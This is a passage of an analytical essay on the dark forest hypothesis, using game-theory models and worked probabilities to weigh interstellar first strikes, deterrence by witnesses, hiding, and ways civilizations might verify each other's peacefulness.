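Korhonen argues that fear should usually prevent an attack, because an attacker must also fear being punished for it. To escape punishment, it must identify all the important targets, hit them, and destroy every means of retaliation, and there must be no third civilization able and willing to punish it. If each of these four conditions is 95 per cent certain, the chance of punishment is still about 18.5 per cent. At 90 per cent, it is about 34 per cent.

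If punishment is as bad as being struck, a 34 per cent chance of it makes striking worth −5 − 0.34 × 95 = −37.3 and raises the threshold from 14 to 43 per cent. An 18.5 per cent chance raises it to about 30 per cent. But multiplying the four probabilities assumes that they are independent. An attacker with excellent intelligence might get everything right or everything wrong, in which case the chance of punishment would be only 5 per cent and the threshold 18 per cent.

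An attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date when its weapons reached a neighbour 200 light years away. The technology it observed might also mislead it about the neighbour's strength. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century captain who sees the sails of pleasure boats off a modern beach and concludes that his galleon has nothing to fear.

Survivors could also rebuild. At 1 per cent growth a year, 5,000 people could become seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen calculates little more than 700 years at the same rate, but that would require growth of about 2 per cent. Either period is short compared with how long a civilization might hope to last, so an attacker seeking permanent safety would have to leave no survivors or keep watch over the ruins.

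Defenders of Liu's argument can reply that a civilization should strike while its neighbour is still confined to one planet and can't retaliate. Korhonen accepts that a civilization might attack because of what its neighbour could become, and calls an attack pointless only if the neighbour could never be a threat. But he argues that a very old civilization with this worry would have placed weapons near most stars long ago, rather than wait for its neighbours to develop technology. Earth's survival is therefore some evidence against old, fearful neighbours, though not against young or distant ones.

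Ou's game allows for failure on both sides. If a strike succeeds with probability *q*, and the target of a failed strike always hits back with the same chance of success, striking first is better when

*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*)

where *r* is the chance that the other side strikes, *K* is the cost of an attack and *M* is the loss from extinction. If *M* is very large, the last term almost disappears. A civilization whose strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time should then attack when *r* is above about 10 per cent, and one whose strikes succeed half the time only when it is above 50. Even an enormous fear of extinction doesn't justify attacking at every risk, because attacking can also lead to extinction.

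A strike also can't stop weapons already on their way. If half the danger in the original game comes from attacks the other side has already launched, striking is worth −5 − 50*p* and the threshold rises from 14 to 25 per cent. Interstellar weapons may take centuries to arrive, so this limitation would matter much more than on Earth.

### Witnesses nobody has detected

A civilization that destroys a harmless neighbour shows everyone watching that it is dangerous. Witnesses might strike it to protect themselves, or to protect others, as some universalists would. Korhonen adds that an apparently weak civilization could be a decoy, set up by a stronger one to lure aggressors into the open.

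Liu's trilogy uses this kind of deterrence. *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice* (Whitman Cobb, 2021) discusses the "swordholder", a person who can broadcast the enemy's location to the rest of the galaxy. The broadcast would also expose Earth, but the threat of it holds off a civilization that humans could not defeat. The dark forest can therefore protect the weaker side as long as both sides fear other civilizations more than each other.

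Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that discovering one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many more we haven't seen. If so many civilizations exist and we are still alive, something may be preventing them from attacking. Two civilizations that both drew this conclusion could avoid attacking each other. They don't specify what the mechanism is, and our survival might just mean that nobody has noticed us.

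Witnesses may also leave it to each other to stop an aggressor. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) applies the volunteer's dilemma to dark forest strikes. Suppose every witness gains 10 if at least one of them stops the aggressor, and each one who acts gives up 5 of that. If each acts just often enough to leave the others indifferent between acting and waiting, the chance that nobody acts is 25% with two witnesses and rises towards 50% as the number of witnesses grows.

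Most models of the decision to strike leave out civilizations that might witness the attack. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines 16 treatments of that decision and finds that ten assume a known set of civilizations. Dam asks how much an undetected civilization could change the decision for one that wants to survive as long as possible.

In one example, a civilization knows that its neighbour will attack it in every period after the first. Over three periods it can expect to be present for 2.63 of them if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, an advantage of 0.72. But undetected civilizations might destroy the aggressor anyway and then help a victim that had held back, or attack one that had struck. In the worst case this makes striking worse by almost 0.9 periods. Striking is therefore sure to remain the better bet, whatever else the civilization believes about them,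 only if the chance that any of them acts is at most

0.722/(0.722 + 0.9) ≈ 0.445

With 200 further periods instead of two, the limit falls to about 4 per cent, because there is more time for help or revenge to make a difference.

This means that someone who gives undetected civilizations an even chance of acting can't justify a strike by facts about the neighbour alone, unless every alternative is known to be fatal. It doesn't show that striking is usually wrong, and the same limit applies to the case for doing nothing. A civilization with good reason to think witnesses would be hostile, or too far away to matter, can still reach a decision.

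Witnesses could even make an attack safer for the attacker. Dam constructs a very contrived case in which a powerful civilization has already found the one deciding whether to attack. If the decider strikes its neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak civilization, which attacks it before the powerful one does and probably fails. The powerful civilization then has less reason to expect its target to still be there, so it uses its only attack elsewhere. Striking raises the decider's expected survival from 1.97 to 4.87 periods out of seven.

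### Whether hiding is possible

Justifying silence requires much weaker assumptions than justifying an attack. Someone who believes in the dark forest could hide from hostile civilizations without attacking others. Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* similarly distinguishes fearing "Space Hitler" from deciding that it is rational to become him.

In Ou's game, a civilization is better off hiding if the expected loss it avoids is greater than the burden of hiding plus the benefits of open contact. The avoided loss is the reduction in the chance of detection, times the added risk of destruction once detected, times the loss from extinction. Suppose hiding reduces the chance of detection from 30 to 10 per cent, detection adds a 20 per cent risk of destruction, and extinction is a loss of 100. Hiding then avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4, so a civilization that expected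 to gain 10 from contact would do better to be visible.

Hiding may also not work. A comment on *Dark Forest Theories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that humans have never made hiding a priority and will probably build something highly visible in the end, such as a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Dam argues that any civilization is always detectable in principle, because it needs physical space and can't be absolutely cold. In the example, hiding is worth only 0.4 if it reduces the chance of detection from 30 to 28 per cent.

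A defender of silence can answer that even a tiny reduction in risk is worthwhile if extinction is bad enough. If extinction counts as a loss of 100,000 instead of 100, the 0.4 becomes 400. But this reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice for a trivial gain in safety. It is also less persuasive for a universalist civilization, which loses less from its own extinction if other civilizations it values survive.

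### Verifying another civilization's ethics

Many of these dangers would shrink if a peaceful civilization could prove that it was peaceful. A message alone can't prove this, because a hostile civilization could send the same one. If 20 per cent of civilizations are hostile and every civilization claims to be universalist, one that makes the claim still has a 20 per cent chance of being hostile. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis would add that the recipient might not understand the message.

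Actions can reveal more than words if they cost a hostile civilization more than a peaceful one. Suppose 80 per cent of peaceful civilizations would dismantle their long-range weapons in view of their neighbours, but only 10 per cent of hostile ones would. Someone who saw this could lower the risk from 20 per cent to

(0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.03

which is well below the threshold of 14 per cent. If 60 per cent of hostile civilizations could fake the dismantling, the risk would fall only to about 16 per cent and the observer would still have a reason to strike. Korhonen thinks that verifying such a display could require a physical visit, which might look like an attack.

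Years of restraint are harder to misread than a message. If a hostile neighbour has a 10 per cent chance of attacking in each century, ten peaceful centuries lower the probability that a neighbour is hostile from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. This holds only if the neighbour knew about the other civilization and could have attacked it during that time, and a sudden leap in technology could still make the neighbour's past behaviour a poor guide.

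A civilization governed by machines might be able to let others inspect how it makes decisions. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes agents that can read each other's source code. If each runs a program that cooperates only with an identical program, neither gains by changing its own, so cooperation is stable. The paper treats such transparency as an upper limit on what agents could achieve and says current systems can't provide it. Transparency would be even harder to establish between planets, because a civilization could send one program by radio and let another control its weapons.

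A civilization may be able to prove its weakness more easily than its goodwill. In Liu's trilogy, the "cosmic safety notice" is a sign to the whole universe that a civilization can't threaten anyone, because it has shut itself inside a region it can never leave. Observers don't need to understand the civilization's language or trust its ethics. But a civilization that gives up the ability to attack also gives up the ability to retaliate, so a step that reassures a frightened neighbour could also tempt one that wants its resources.
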